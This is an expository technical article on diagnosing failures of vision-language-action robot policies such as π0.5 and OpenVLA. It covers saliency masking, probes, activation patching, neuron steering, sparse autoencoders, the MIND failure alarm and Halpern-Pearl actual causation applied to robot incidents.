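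A robot can go to the wrong object even when its vision works. In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified 381 attempts by π0.5 under changed instructions or scenes. The robot followed a behaviour it had learned for a known task in 69% of them, and its movement became incoherent in only 4%. In nine attempts, they swapped two objects and then shifted the one now in the requested object's usual place. The arm followed the shifted object every time, which shows that its visual tracking worked even though it had the wrong target.

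### Which part of the image mattered

An investigator can also ask which regions of the image influenced a command. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, blur random patches of the image, run the policy again and measure how far the predicted action moves. After 100 random patterns, each patch has a score:

S_i = average of ‖a′ − a‖² over the patterns that blur patch i

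Here a is the original action and a′ is the action from the blurred image. If blurring the bowl changes the action a lot and blurring the wall doesn't, the action depended on the bowl. For a policy that starts from random noise, every run has to use the logged noise.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues then count how many of the most influential patches show irrelevant content, such as walls, reflections or unrelated objects. Across 41 tasks, π0.5 tended to succeed less often when a higher share of these patches was irrelevant (correlation −0.77, the strongest result across the five cut-offs they tried). This may partly be because 23 of the 41 tasks were missing from the training data, and unfamiliar scenes could both reduce success and spread influence to irrelevant patches.

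Analysing one moment took 5.18 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for a normal run of the model. That is too slow to use while the robot moves, but analysing a 30-second attempt afterwards, at two chunks a second, would take about five minutes. In a real kitchen, someone would also have to mark which parts of the image are irrelevant.

A high score for the wall suggests a perception fault, but a high score for the bowl is ambiguous, because a policy that misjudges the bowl's position depends on those patches just as much as one that gets it right. Scores for words are ambiguous too. *Explaining Navigation Decisions* (2026) describes a robot that turned toward a stove it should have passed. The stove in the image and the word "stove" scored high, while "passing by" scored lower, and the paper concludes that the robot found the landmark but neglected the action. That is plausible, but an investigator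 should check it by rewording the instruction and seeing whether the robot then passes the stove.

### Finding the object and reaching elsewhere

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, come closest to separating perception from decision inside a VLA. They swapped the requested object with another and recorded where the gripper first closed. Both π0 and π0.5 usually closed it where the requested object had stood in training.

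The researchers then looked at attention, the weights that determine how much one token draws on another. In π0.5, the tokens for the object's name attended to the moved object 6.4 times as much as to an average part of the image. In π0, they attended to it about as much as to an average part. Both models make the same mistake, but π0 may have failed to connect the name with the object in its new place, while π0.5 apparently made the connection and still directed the robot elsewhere.

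Attention alone doesn't show that the network used this information. Zhang, Li and colleagues therefore blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the movement. On the first route, image tokens take in the instruction and the action expert then reads those image tokens. On the second, the action expert reads the instruction directly. They ran π0.5 200 times in each condition:

| Condition | Gripper closed on the moved object |
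|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 29 |
| Route through the image blocked | 0 |
| Direct route blocked | 64 |

Information about the object's new place was therefore already guiding some movements, but the direct route often overrode it. In the original scenes, where both routes point to the same place, 199 of 200 attempts stayed on target when the direct route was blocked. An ordinary test would therefore not have revealed the conflict. π0 never reached for the moved object under either block.

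I would call π0.5's error a bad decision in many of these runs but not all, because 136 of the 200 attempts still missed the object after the researchers blocked the direct route. These counts describe groups of runs, so to examine one failed grasp, an investigator could load the logged images, instruction and noise, block the direct route, and check whether the new action chunk heads for the bowl.

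## What can be read from inside the model?

The experiment that blocked a route inside π0.5 worked on the network's activations, the numbers inside its layers. An investigator who has the logged inputs and the model's weights can recompute these numbers for the moment when the gripper closed 3 cm short of the bowl. Interpreting them is harder, because one layer of π0.5's vision-language part produces about 1.6 million unlabeled numbers every time the model runs.

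### Probes

A probe is a small model that predicts a fact about the scene from the activations. The usual kind is linear:

ŷ = w · h + b

Here h is the activation vector of a token and ŷ is the estimate, for example the bowl's distance from the robot. Researchers record many runs in a simulator that supplies the true distance, choose w and b to make the errors small, and test the probe on other runs. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues) studies how far such linear methods can separate the features that matter for action in several VLA architectures. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which probes on OpenVLA decoded facts such as object positions with over 90% accuracy in most layers.

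Suppose a probe puts the missed bowl at 37 cm when it stood at 40 cm. If the probe's usual error is well below 3 cm, this suggests a perception fault. A reading of 40 cm is weaker evidence against a perception fault, because a network can contain information that doesn't affect the movement. For example, Grant and colleagues found that in the late layers of every model they tested that takes instructions, a linear probe identified the type of prompt (correct, empty, negated and so on) with over 99% accuracy. Yet when they told π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 runs.

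A probe can also succeed for reasons unrelated to the model's training. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a random frame in which a fact is true than to a random frame in which it is false, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the vision-language part of a π0.5 model that ran a real arm, probes reached a median of 0.998. In a copy with untrained weights, they still reached 0.87, because information from the image and the joint readings passes through random weights too. In the action expert of the untrained copy, probes reached only 0.51, so the high scores in the trained action expert do come from training.

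### Replacing activations

Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another and measures what changes. Wulff and Cangelosi used it in their study of altered instructions. They ran the model on the original instruction and stored its activations, ran it on the altered one, and then repeated the second run with the stored activations in one layer ℓ. The effect of that layer is

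effect(ℓ) = M(altered run with layer ℓ restored) − M(altered run)

where M measures how far the predicted movement is from the demonstrated one. Suppose that changing "left" to "right" raises M from 0.2 to 0.8, and restoring one layer brings it back to 0.3. That layer then carried most of the difference between the two instructions. A probe can't establish this, because it leaves the model's output alone.

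Patching is slow because each combination of layer and position needs its own run. An action expert with 18 layers and 50 action positions needs 900 runs for one moment, which takes 72 seconds at 0.08 seconds a run. The fast approximation avoids this delay but is unreliable on π0.5. The layers that carry the instruction's effect also differ between models. In GR00T N1.7, the instruction acted mainly through early layers where the action expert reads from the vision-language part, while in π0.5 it acted through the earliest layers and some later ones.

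Grant and colleagues extended patching to whole attempts. They recorded a successful run of one task, A. Then they gave the robot a different scene and the instruction for another task, B, and at every step overwrote activations with the recorded ones. In π0.5 they did this in the last two layers of the action expert, at all 50 positions of the action chunk. To see which task the robot followed, they compared each action a with the actions from ordinary runs of A and B:

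Δ = cos(a, a_A) − cos(a, a_B)

The cosine is 1 when two actions point in the same direction. They counted Δ above 0.05 as following A and Δ below −0.05 as following B, and left out everything in between. The table includes two smaller models, X-VLA and SmolVLA:

| Model | Followed task A | Completed task B |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 2.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 5.0% |
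| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 0.0% |

The figure for π0.5 covers 1,968 episodes, and only 0.3% of its steps were too close to call. For X-VLA that share was 60.0%, so its 99.8% applies only to the other 40.0% of steps. Comparing the hand's velocity instead of the actions lowers the GR00T figure to 6.7%. SmolVLA's 52.1% combines two results. The model followed A 78.6% of the time when the recorded activations went into its action expert and 25.6% when they went into its vision-language part. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to its layers alternating between reading the vision-language part and reading the action tokens.

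On a real arm, activations recorded during one task made π0.5 perform that task instead of the requested one in 26 of 26 attempts. When the two tasks were swapped, this happened in 18 of 26 attempts. It never happened in 49 attempts without the recorded activations, and it happened once in 48 attempts with random changes of the same size. These controls make the results of the 50 runs with the moved block more convincing. In those runs, the arm always went to the block's recorded position, 10 to 15 cm from where the block actually was.

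Grant and colleagues conclude that the policy runs a motor program tied to fixed coordinates, and that this explains why small shifts in object positions make VLAs fail. The first claim is well supported for the layers they replaced, but the second is less secure because those layers, the last two of the action expert, come just before the output. Ahmed and colleagues report that 57 to 59% of the variation in π0.5's action expert at its last denoising step copies the action being written. Replaying those layers is therefore close to replaying the recorded commands, which would send any arm to the old position. Without the replay, the same policy moved the arm to the block's new position, so its earlier layers were using the current image.

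In another of their experiments, π0.5 succeeded in 6% of attempts on one set of LIBERO tasks when given an empty instruction. When they inserted activations recorded in the vision-language part under the correct instruction, success rose to 80%, close to the normal 90%. Information about the goal evidently passes through that part of the network.

### Steering with neurons

Steering changes chosen activations while the robot runs and doesn't need a second recording. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, were the first to apply it to VLAs on the basis of what individual neurons mean. They used the network's feed-forward layers, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

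FFN(x) = Σ f_i(x) w_i

The weight f_i(x) is neuron i's activation, which depends on the input x, while the vector w_i stays the same. Comparing w_i with the model's vocabulary shows which words it makes more likely. If several of these words relate to slowness, neuron i is a candidate "slow" neuron. Häon and colleagues selected clusters of such neurons and held their activations at a fixed value.

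In simulation, OpenVLA moved the robot's hand on average 27.7% farther with "fast" neuron clusters held on than with "slow" ones. A second test used a real arm controlled by π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs tokens. Holding "low" neurons on made the arm carry a toy penguin lower, and holding "slow" neurons on shortened the predicted movements. The "high" and "fast" neurons made little difference, perhaps because the arm's usual movement was already high and fast. Randomly chosen neurons also had little effect, which suggests that the meaning of the neurons mattered.

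A direction that the network learned from language can influence how a robot arm moves. But if a robot approaches a bowl too slowly, an investigator still has to check whether the "slow" neurons were unusually active in that run. Häon and colleagues warn that a cluster can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck", and that a vector associated with "up" in one setting may behave differently in another.

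### Sparse autoencoders

Many neurons have no single meaning. A network represents more quantities than a layer has numbers, so one number contributes to several quantities and one quantity spreads over several numbers. Researchers call this superposition. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo it by rewriting an activation vector x as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Its encoder computes how strongly each feature is on, and its decoder rebuilds the vector:

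α_i = γ_i × ReLU(w_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = c + Σ α_i u_i

Here u_i is the direction of feature i, γ_i is a learned scale, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. Training adjusts w_i, b_i, γ_i, u_i and c to make this loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ α_i

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalizes features for being on. If x has size s along a direction that doesn't overlap with the others, the loss for that direction is (s − α)² + λα, which is smallest at α = s − λ/2, or at zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a component of 0.05 becomes zero and one of 0.9 becomes 0.8. Most features are therefore off at any moment. In one of the OpenVLA autoencoders that Ahmed and colleagues trained, about 50 of 16,384 were on for a typical vector. Other researchers drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features.

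The training uses no labels, so people have to work out afterwards what each feature means. Swann and colleagues examined a random sample of 120 features from π0.5 and OpenVLA, and could match 95 of them (79%) to a recognisable event or visual state. Many of these features responded only to a particular scene or training episode. To count them, Swann and colleagues measured how many episodes each feature fired in, how often it switched on, how strongly, and for how long. They then trained a classifier on hand-labelled examples:

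| Model and dataset | Features | Memorised |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5, DROID (varied real-world scenes) | 6,649 | 89.2% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 7,175 | 97.4% |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 9,389 | 99.6% |

A few general features had clear effects when Swann and colleagues steered with them. One was active when the hand was above an object, just before a grasp, and steering with it made the arm hover over the object without picking it up. Another was active while the arm carried something, and steering with it made the arm skip the grasp and go straight to the destination. Many other features were active in equally clear patterns, but steering with them had little or unpredictable effect.

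The order of the rows is more reliable than the exact percentages. Each classifier learned from only 30 labelled features, and a general feature that responds to a rare event can be classified as memorised. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) adds three measures to the same four, but its classifier also depends on a sample of features that people audited. Swann and colleagues averaged all tokens at a given moment before training the autoencoder. Most of the tokens are image patches, so the average contains little information specific to the instruction. Ahmed and colleagues argue that training the autoencoder this way explains the shortage of general features.

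### When a good reconstruction stops the robot

Averaging a model's activations can remove information the robot needs. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction and let the robot continue. When they averaged the 50 action tokens before reconstructing them, success fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the normalised reconstruction error was at most 0.05. The average no longer showed whether the robot was approaching an object, handling it or finishing the task. In the same comparison on other models, averaging lowered success from 80% to 7% on OpenVLA-OFT, made almost no difference on SmolVLA, and raised it from 51% to 80% on X-VLA. The drop on OpenVLA-OFT disappeared when they used another method to write the reconstruction back into the model.

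Keeping the tokens separate isn't always enough. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), an autoencoder that kept them separate explained 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer of OpenVLA. But when its reconstruction replaced the original activations, the robot's success rate dropped from 68% to zero. Small errors pushed movement tokens into the wrong bins, and the arm typically stopped moving. π0.5, which doesn't use bins, still succeeded at least 95% of the time. Before relying on an autoencoder's features, an investigator should check that the robot still works with the reconstruction in place.

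Jin and colleagues then removed single features and measured how often the robot succeeded. They chose features that changed sharply at recurring events in the hand's path, such as an approach or a release. In OpenVLA, removing one such feature lowered success from 68.0% to 48.8% on average, while removing a random feature had no measurable effect. In π0.5's vision-language part, removing a single feature rarely affected success. In its action expert, removing a top-ranked feature cut average success from 96.4% to between 0% and 15.2%, depending on the layer.

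A collapse like this shows that the action expert depends on the feature, but not what the feature represents. A feature may also be relevant even if removing it has no effect, because other features may carry the same information. Grant and colleagues found that removing a single feature changed nothing in 28 to 92% of the combinations of concept and task they tested.

Subtler changes can be more informative. When Jin and colleagues amplified one feature of π0.5's action expert by 50%, the arm lifted a bowl 6.1 cm higher and still completed all 30 attempts. They had picked that feature at random, so their ranking had not identified it as important. They acknowledge that the meaning of individual features is still unclear.

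### MIND, step by step

Ahmed and colleagues' method, MIND (Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Diagnosis), combines an autoencoder, a naming rule, steering and an alarm. In their main example, a gripper closes short of a bowl, and MIND is meant to show whether the policy estimated the bowl's position incorrectly or issued the command to close too early.

**Training.** MIND trains an autoencoder on each token separately, with four times as many features as the layer has numbers.

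**Naming.** Before examining any activations, the researchers fix a list of concepts. Some describe the state of the scene, such as "bowl grasped", and others describe a decision, such as "gripper closes next". The simulator labels every frame. For each feature and concept they compute

precision = (firings with the concept true) / (all firings)

recall = (firings with the concept true) / (all cases with the concept true)

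If a feature fires 200 times and the gripper closes next in 190 of those cases, its precision for the concept "gripper closes next" is 0.95. If the gripper closes next in 1,000 cases overall, the feature's recall is 0.19. A feature can be named after a concept only if its precision is at least 0.9, its recall is at least 0.05, and it fires at least 50 times. If several concepts qualify, the feature gets the one with the highest recall. The name counts only if it passes the same test on episodes that were not used to choose it.

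This procedure is stricter than having a person pick a name from examples. In OpenVLA, between 15 and 31 decision features and between 13 and 28 state features kept their names when tested from new starting positions, depending on the set of tasks. No single neurons kept their names, and neither did any features from an autoencoder trained on a copy of OpenVLA with untrained weights. The outcome still depends somewhat on chance. Two autoencoders that started from different random numbers shared 81 to 83% of their named features, and 73% of those had the same name.

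A decision feature is named after a concept it occurs with, which doesn't prove that the feature influences the robot. To test for influence, the researchers clamp the feature, holding it at 1.5 times its highest recorded value while the robot runs. In OpenVLA this worked for 12 of 14 motion concepts. The share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while clamping other features raised it by no more than 8 percentage points. All 14 concepts were movements or turns of the arm, so the test doesn't cover the feature for closing the gripper, which matters most for the missed bowl.

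In π0.5, clamping the feature named for movement along +x had the opposite effect. The share of steps in that direction fell from 36% to 6%, compared with 48% when random features were clamped. Directions fitted to the labels, including one for closing the gripper, also pointed against the direction that would cause the named action, so the autoencoder isn't responsible for the reversal. The best predictor of an action in π0.5 can therefore be a poor guide to how to cause it. An investigator who amplified a "close the gripper" feature and saw the gripper stay open could wrongly reject a name that predicts the robot's behaviour well.

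**The alarm.** For each named feature, MIND keeps five numbers: whether it is on, how often it was on during the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it recently switched. The alarm multiplies each number z_j by a weight w_j and adds the results:

s = w₀ + Σ w_j z_j

The researchers choose the weights so that s is high in failing attempts and low in successful ones. The alarm goes off when s stays above a threshold for three frames.

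**The split.** Let z̄_j be the average of z_j in successful attempts and s̄ the corresponding score. Subtracting one score from the other removes w₀ and leaves

s − s̄ = Σ w_j (z_j − z̄_j)

Each term belongs to a named feature, so adding up the terms for each concept divides the alarm into named contributions with nothing left over. With invented numbers for the missed bowl, where each value is the share of the last 16 frames in which the feature was on:

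| Concept | Usual value | Failed run | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper closes next | 0.1 | 0.6 | 4 | +2.0 |
| Bowl grasped | 0.4 | 0.0 | −3 | +1.2 |
| Gripper near bowl | 0.5 | 0.0 | −2 | +1.0 |
| Arm goes down next | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1 | +0.1 |
| **Total** | | | | **+4.3** |

The ranking suggests that the policy closed the gripper too early, while the feature for being near the bowl was still inactive. A language model then turns the record into a short note.

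The split exactly describes the alarm's arithmetic, but it doesn't describe the policy. The weights come from the alarm, and if two features usually occur together, different weights could give more credit to the second one and work equally well. In practice, the rankings were fairly stable. When the researchers refitted the alarm twenty times on resampled data, its top concept stayed among the first three in a median of 90 to 95% of the refits.

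Real cases are also less clear-cut than the table. In one failed attempt by OpenVLA to pick up the black bowl, the decision to close the gripper contributed 30% of the evidence. Another 32% came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame. Their inactivity shows that something was unusual but doesn't identify what it was.

### How well MIND works

An alarm's AUROC is the probability that it scores a failed attempt higher than a successful one. On simulated π0.5, MIND reached 0.991, and an alarm that used the full activation reached 0.988. This tie shows that restricting an alarm to named features need not make it worse. MIND raised false alarms in 3% of the 88 successful attempts and the full-activation alarm in 6%, a difference of only two or three attempts. But the π0.5 result comes from a tree-based version of the alarm, so the exact split into a sum doesn't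 apply to it.

Detection was much weaker on a real arm running π0.5. MIND scored 0.70 on a task with a pot and a lid and 0.60 on one with cups, compared with 0.74 and 0.61 for the full activation. With so few attempts, none of these results is clearly better than chance. Ahmed and colleagues blame the recordings, which were short because the operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong. As evidence, they show that OpenVLA's simulated failures remain detectable with equally few attempts, but that comparison changes the model and the setting as well as the length of the recordings.

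The explanations were often wrong. The note named the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. A mechanical rule that used the same record was right in 16, so the language model isn't the main problem. On simulated π0.5, the note was right for about a third of the detected failures. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the listed concepts don't cover the phases that distinguish one type of failure from another. On the real arm, for instance, features for holding the lid fired briefly in attempts where the hand never grasped it, and the note then described the missed grasp as a failure to place the lid.

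This is a better record for detecting failures than for explaining them. Other systems can also detect failures without naming any features, so the case for MIND depends on whether its feature names help explain failures.

### Reading the missed bowl

Suppose that the feature for "gripper closes next" is on. The investigator can compare the feature for "gripper near bowl" with the true position of the hand:

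| "Gripper near bowl" feature | True position of the hand | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| On | At the bowl | Normal grasp |
| On | Short of the bowl | Perception fault: the network misjudged the distance |
| Off | Short of the bowl | Bad decision: the gripper closed too early |
| Off | At the bowl | The feature missed the event, or the network failed to register the bowl |

MIND's own diagnosis of an early closure corresponds to the third row. Its weak point is that it relies on a feature being off. A feature can be labeled with a recall of 5%, so it may be off in 95% of the cases in which the gripper is near the bowl. The investigator needs to know the feature's recall during normal grasps before concluding anything from its being off.

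Perception faults are harder still. The naming rule keeps only features that agree with the true state of the scene at least 90% of the time they fire, but in the second row the feature and the scene disagree. A feature that often fired when the network misjudged the distance would fail this precision test and lose its name. The method therefore favours features that track the actual scene, although the investigator wants to know what the network registered. If such a feature stays off because the hand really is too far away, the table suggests a bad decision, even though another part of the network may have misjudged the bowl's position.

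The concepts may also be too coarse. If the simulator counts any distance under 5 cm as "near", the feature could be on both in a perfect grasp and in one that falls 3 cm short. A probe for the bowl's distance in centimetres would be more useful, and the investigator could add one afterwards. But no list of concepts will cover every failure, and a mistake that nobody thought to include can appear only as a change in features whose names don't describe it.

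Even a correct reading only describes the network's activations when the gripper closed. Establishing whether the early decision caused this miss requires a further test on the same run.

### Access to the weights

All of these methods require the model's weights, so the owner of a robot that uses a closed model would have to ask the supplier to run the analysis.

The supplier would also need to prepare before a failure. Ahmed and colleagues trained each OpenVLA autoencoder on three to four million activation vectors, and the feature names depend on labelled recordings of the same robot doing similar tasks. Swann and colleagues estimated that storing the separate tokens from a single layer of π0.5 would take about 3.5 terabytes for 2,000 episodes. Fine-tuning changes the activations, so a feature name that held up in every test on one version of a model may not hold up on the next. A supplier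 that updates its model every few weeks would have to repeat the tests each time and keep the autoencoder and feature names for every version that ran on a robot.

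## When can one internal component be called the cause of a particular failure?

If the activations suggest that the policy closed the gripper too early, an investigator can rerun the attempt with that decision changed. If the fingers then close around the bowl, the early decision caused the miss. If they still miss, the decision may have been irrelevant, or it may have caused the original miss while another part of the network caused the miss in the rerun. Philosophers and computer scientists call the problem of determining what caused one particular event "actual causation".

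### Two rocks and one bottle

The simplest test for a cause is the but-for test, also used by courts, which says that A caused B if B would not have happened without A. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) uses a standard example to show where this test fails. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, both with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so her throw fails the but-for test even though her rock shattered the bottle.

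Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl proposed a way around this in 2001. They describe the situation with variables and equations, and apply the but-for test under a contingency, which means that they hold some of the other variables fixed. In the example, the equations are:

Suzy hits = Suzy throws

Billy hits = Billy throws and Suzy does not hit

Bottle shatters = Suzy hits or Billy hits

The 2001 version allowed contingencies that never happened, such as Billy not throwing, and needed an extra clause to stop Billy's throw from counting as a cause too. Other researchers found counterexamples. In the 2015 definition, the investigator may hold variables only at the values they actually had. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, so the investigator can hold "Billy hits" false. The bottle then survives if Suzy doesn't throw, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because without it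 Suzy's rock still hits the bottle and shatters it, whatever the investigator holds fixed.

In general, let φ be the event, such as a failure, and let X be one or more variables with the actual values x. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ if:

1. X = x and φ both happened.
2. For some other value x′ and some set W of other variables, φ does not happen when X is set to x′ and W stays at its actual values.
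3. No smaller part of X meets the first two conditions.

When W is empty, this is the but-for test. The third condition, minimality, excludes irrelevant events from the cause. Without it, the combination of dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would count as a cause of a forest fire.

Some events have only joint causes. If lightning and an arsonist's match would each be enough to burn down a forest, neither is a cause alone, but the two together are. The image with both fog and blur was similar, since removing only one of them hardly lowered the risk of failure.

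Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility. Suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single vote decided it, but if five voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. Each of the 11 voters therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/(5 + 1), or 1/6. Under the 2015 definition, the degree is 1/k, where k is the smallest number of variables the investigator has to change or hold fixed. Suzy's throw gets 1/2, because the investigator changes her throw and holds "Billy hits" fixed, while Billy's throw gets 0.

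These degrees need not add up to 1. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has a responsibility of 1. *AUDITA* (2026), which applies the definition to incidents involving several AI agents, makes the same point. Responsibility also differs from blame. Suppose only one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has live bullets, and none of them knows which one. That marksman has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but Chockler and Halpern give all ten a degree of blame of 1/10, because blame depends on what a person knew or should have known.

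Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of actual causation is the right one, so he tries only to show that a definition is useful. What counts as a cause also depends on which variables the model includes. In one of his examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. If the model has no variables for whether each rock hits, it can't distinguish Suzy's throw from Billy's, and only the two throws together count as a cause. Similarly, how an investigator divides a neural network into components can change which component counts as the cause of a failure.

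### Backups inside the network and outside it

When one component of a neural network is disrupted, others can compensate, so the change in output can understate how much that component contributed. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. They replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the model's original preferred word. Often a later attention layer contributed more, while layers that normally lower the word's score lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle of the network, where they restored about 70% of the score the word had lost. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same behaviour for individual attention heads, where the repair was also incomplete.

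If a layer that adds 10 points to a word's score is knocked out, later layers may restore 70% of the loss, so the score falls by only 3 points. An investigator who looks only at this drop would greatly underestimate what the layer did in the original run. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible part is the original layer or the circuits that compensate for it, and suggest using actual causation to answer this.

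Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, distinguishes two kinds of redundancy in a network. In the first, removing one part activates a backup, which an investigator can find by testing again with the first part gone. In the second, two parts are active at once and either is enough to produce the result, so removing them one at a time reveals neither. When Mueller wrote, nobody had demonstrated the second kind in a large language model, where contributions more often add up.

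All of this evidence comes from language models. In VLAs, Grant, Zhao and Wang sometimes removed a single feature and nothing changed, which could equally mean that a backup took over or that the feature was irrelevant.

Feedback from outside the network can also lead a robot's policy to undo a repair at later steps. A single run of the model can't reveal this, because the policy reacts to images that the cameras record only after the robot has moved.

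Even if each step in a chain of events depends on the one before it, the last step may not depend on the first. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, an investigator may show that fog changed a feature and that the feature influences the gripper, but the gripper might have closed the same way without the fog.

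### Four conditions for a robot

Ko applies the 2015 definition to robots. The definition requires equations without loops, so Ko treats each component at each time step as a separate variable and lets a simulator supply the equations for the outside world. The investigator then chooses which components to change, what values to give them, which others to freeze at their recorded values, and what outcome to measure. Ko considers the question well posed if it meets four conditions:

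- **Any time step.** The investigator may change components at any step or at several, because a fault can build up.
- **Realistic values.** Some sequence of observations could have produced the new value in this policy.
- **Backups searched for each incident.** The investigator looks for the components to freeze in this particular run and does not fix the list in advance.
- **The whole rerun.** The outcome is whether the failure still happens by the end, rather than whether the next command changes.

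For the missed bowl, the investigator could replace the activation linked to closing the gripper with its value from a normal approach, then let the simulated robot finish the attempt. If the grasp succeeds, the activation is a but-for cause. The investigator needs to look for backups only if the gripper closes early again at the next chunk.

### A robot that does not brake

Ko's toy example has a robot driving at 1 m/s toward a person 2 m away. The failure is coming within 0.3 m of the person. Every tenth of a second, the policy sets the acceleration

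a = −2h(1 − s) + g, with g = 4 × max(0, 1 − v)

where v is the speed. The hazard signal h is 1 when a person is in view, and would brake the robot at 2 m/s². The suppressor s blocks this braking while a task is active. The drive g accelerates the robot whenever it falls below 1 m/s.

In the incident, h = 1 and s = 1, so the braking term is zero. The robot is already at full speed, so g is zero too. It covers the 1.7 m to the limit in 1.7 seconds. Reruns with different changes give these results:

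| Change | Robot crosses the limit after |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 s |
| Person hidden from the camera (h = 0) | 1.7 s |
| Drive frozen at zero | 1.7 s |
| Suppressor off for the first step | 1.8 s |
| Suppressor off throughout | 3.3 s |
| Suppressor off throughout, drive frozen at zero | Never |

Turning the suppressor off for one step slows the robot to 0.8 m/s, and the drive soon brings it back to full speed. The robot loses about 5 cm, which delays the breach to the next tenth of a second. With the suppressor off throughout, the robot slows until braking and drive cancel out:

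−2 + 4(1 − v) = 0, so v = 0.5 m/s

At half speed the robot still reaches the person. It stops, after about 0.25 m, only when the investigator also freezes the drive at its recorded value of zero. The suppressor is therefore an actual cause. Its responsibility is 1/2 because the investigator had to change one component and freeze another, so k = 2. A component that the investigator changes at many steps counts only once.

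The result depends on how the failure is defined. In the rerun at 0.5 m/s, the robot arrives with a quarter of the original kinetic energy. If the failure were defined as "comes within 0.3 m at more than 0.6 m/s", turning off the suppressor would prevent it, and the suppressor would be a but-for cause with a responsibility of 1. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, faced this problem with a simulated car. Removing one obstacle could make the car hit a different one, so they counted a crash as the same failure only if the car hit the same obstacle as before.

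### What the usual methods leave out

Ko compares common interpretability methods with the four conditions:

| Method | Any time step | Realistic values | Backups searched | Whole rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes and sparse autoencoders | No | No | No | No |
| Masking parts of the image | No | No | No | Yes |
| Activation patching | No | No | No | No |
| Steering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Probes and autoencoders miss all four because they only read the network without changing it. In the toy example, a probe would correctly find that the policy had detected the person, but not why it failed to brake. Patching the suppressor at one step would produce a large change in acceleration, from 0 to −2 m/s², but hardly affect the outcome. Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction, which swap activations to test a hypothesis about how a network works, also miss all four.

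The table shows how researchers usually apply these methods, and some of the gaps are easy to close. Grant, Zhao and Wang patched activations at every step and recorded which task the robot completed, so their experiments met the conditions on time steps and outcome. But they did not search for backups in each incident, and the policy might not have been able to produce the patched states by itself.

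Patching can produce unrealistic activations even when every patched number comes from a real run. Suppose two activations, plotted as coordinates, always fall within a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are on its edge. Replacing the zero in the second with the 1 from the first gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that enough swaps of this kind produce activations outside the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the axes. They also found unnatural activations in tests of three common methods, including sparse autoencoders. Some of these deviations are harmless because later layers ignore them, but others can activate pathways that are inactive in normal operation. The robot may then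 succeed for a reason unrelated to the original failure.

In the toy example, an investigator can also get a misleading but-for result by steering the suppressor to −1, which is outside its possible range of 0 to 1. The braking doubles to 4 m/s² and the robot stops without any change to the drive. Ahmed and colleagues' test of their named features has a similar weakness, because they held each feature above its highest recorded value.

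### Could an investigator run this test?

The test requires a simulator that reproduces the original failure and responds correctly to changes. Ko assumes the simulator is faithful and deterministic, which is plausible for a robot rolling across a floor but much less so for one gripping the rim of a bowl. If small variations in friction decide whether the simulated grasp works, reruns can show that a repair lowers the risk of failure, but not that it would have prevented the recorded failure.

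Finding the cause is also computationally hard. Halpern proves that deciding whether a single variable is an actual cause is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Elimelech and colleagues searched for the smallest set of obstacles that reproduces a crash on an otherwise empty track. An exhaustive search took a median of 64 simulated runs with 6 obstacles and 1,024 with 12. Ranking the obstacles by estimated responsibility before searching reduced the median for 12 obstacles to 335.

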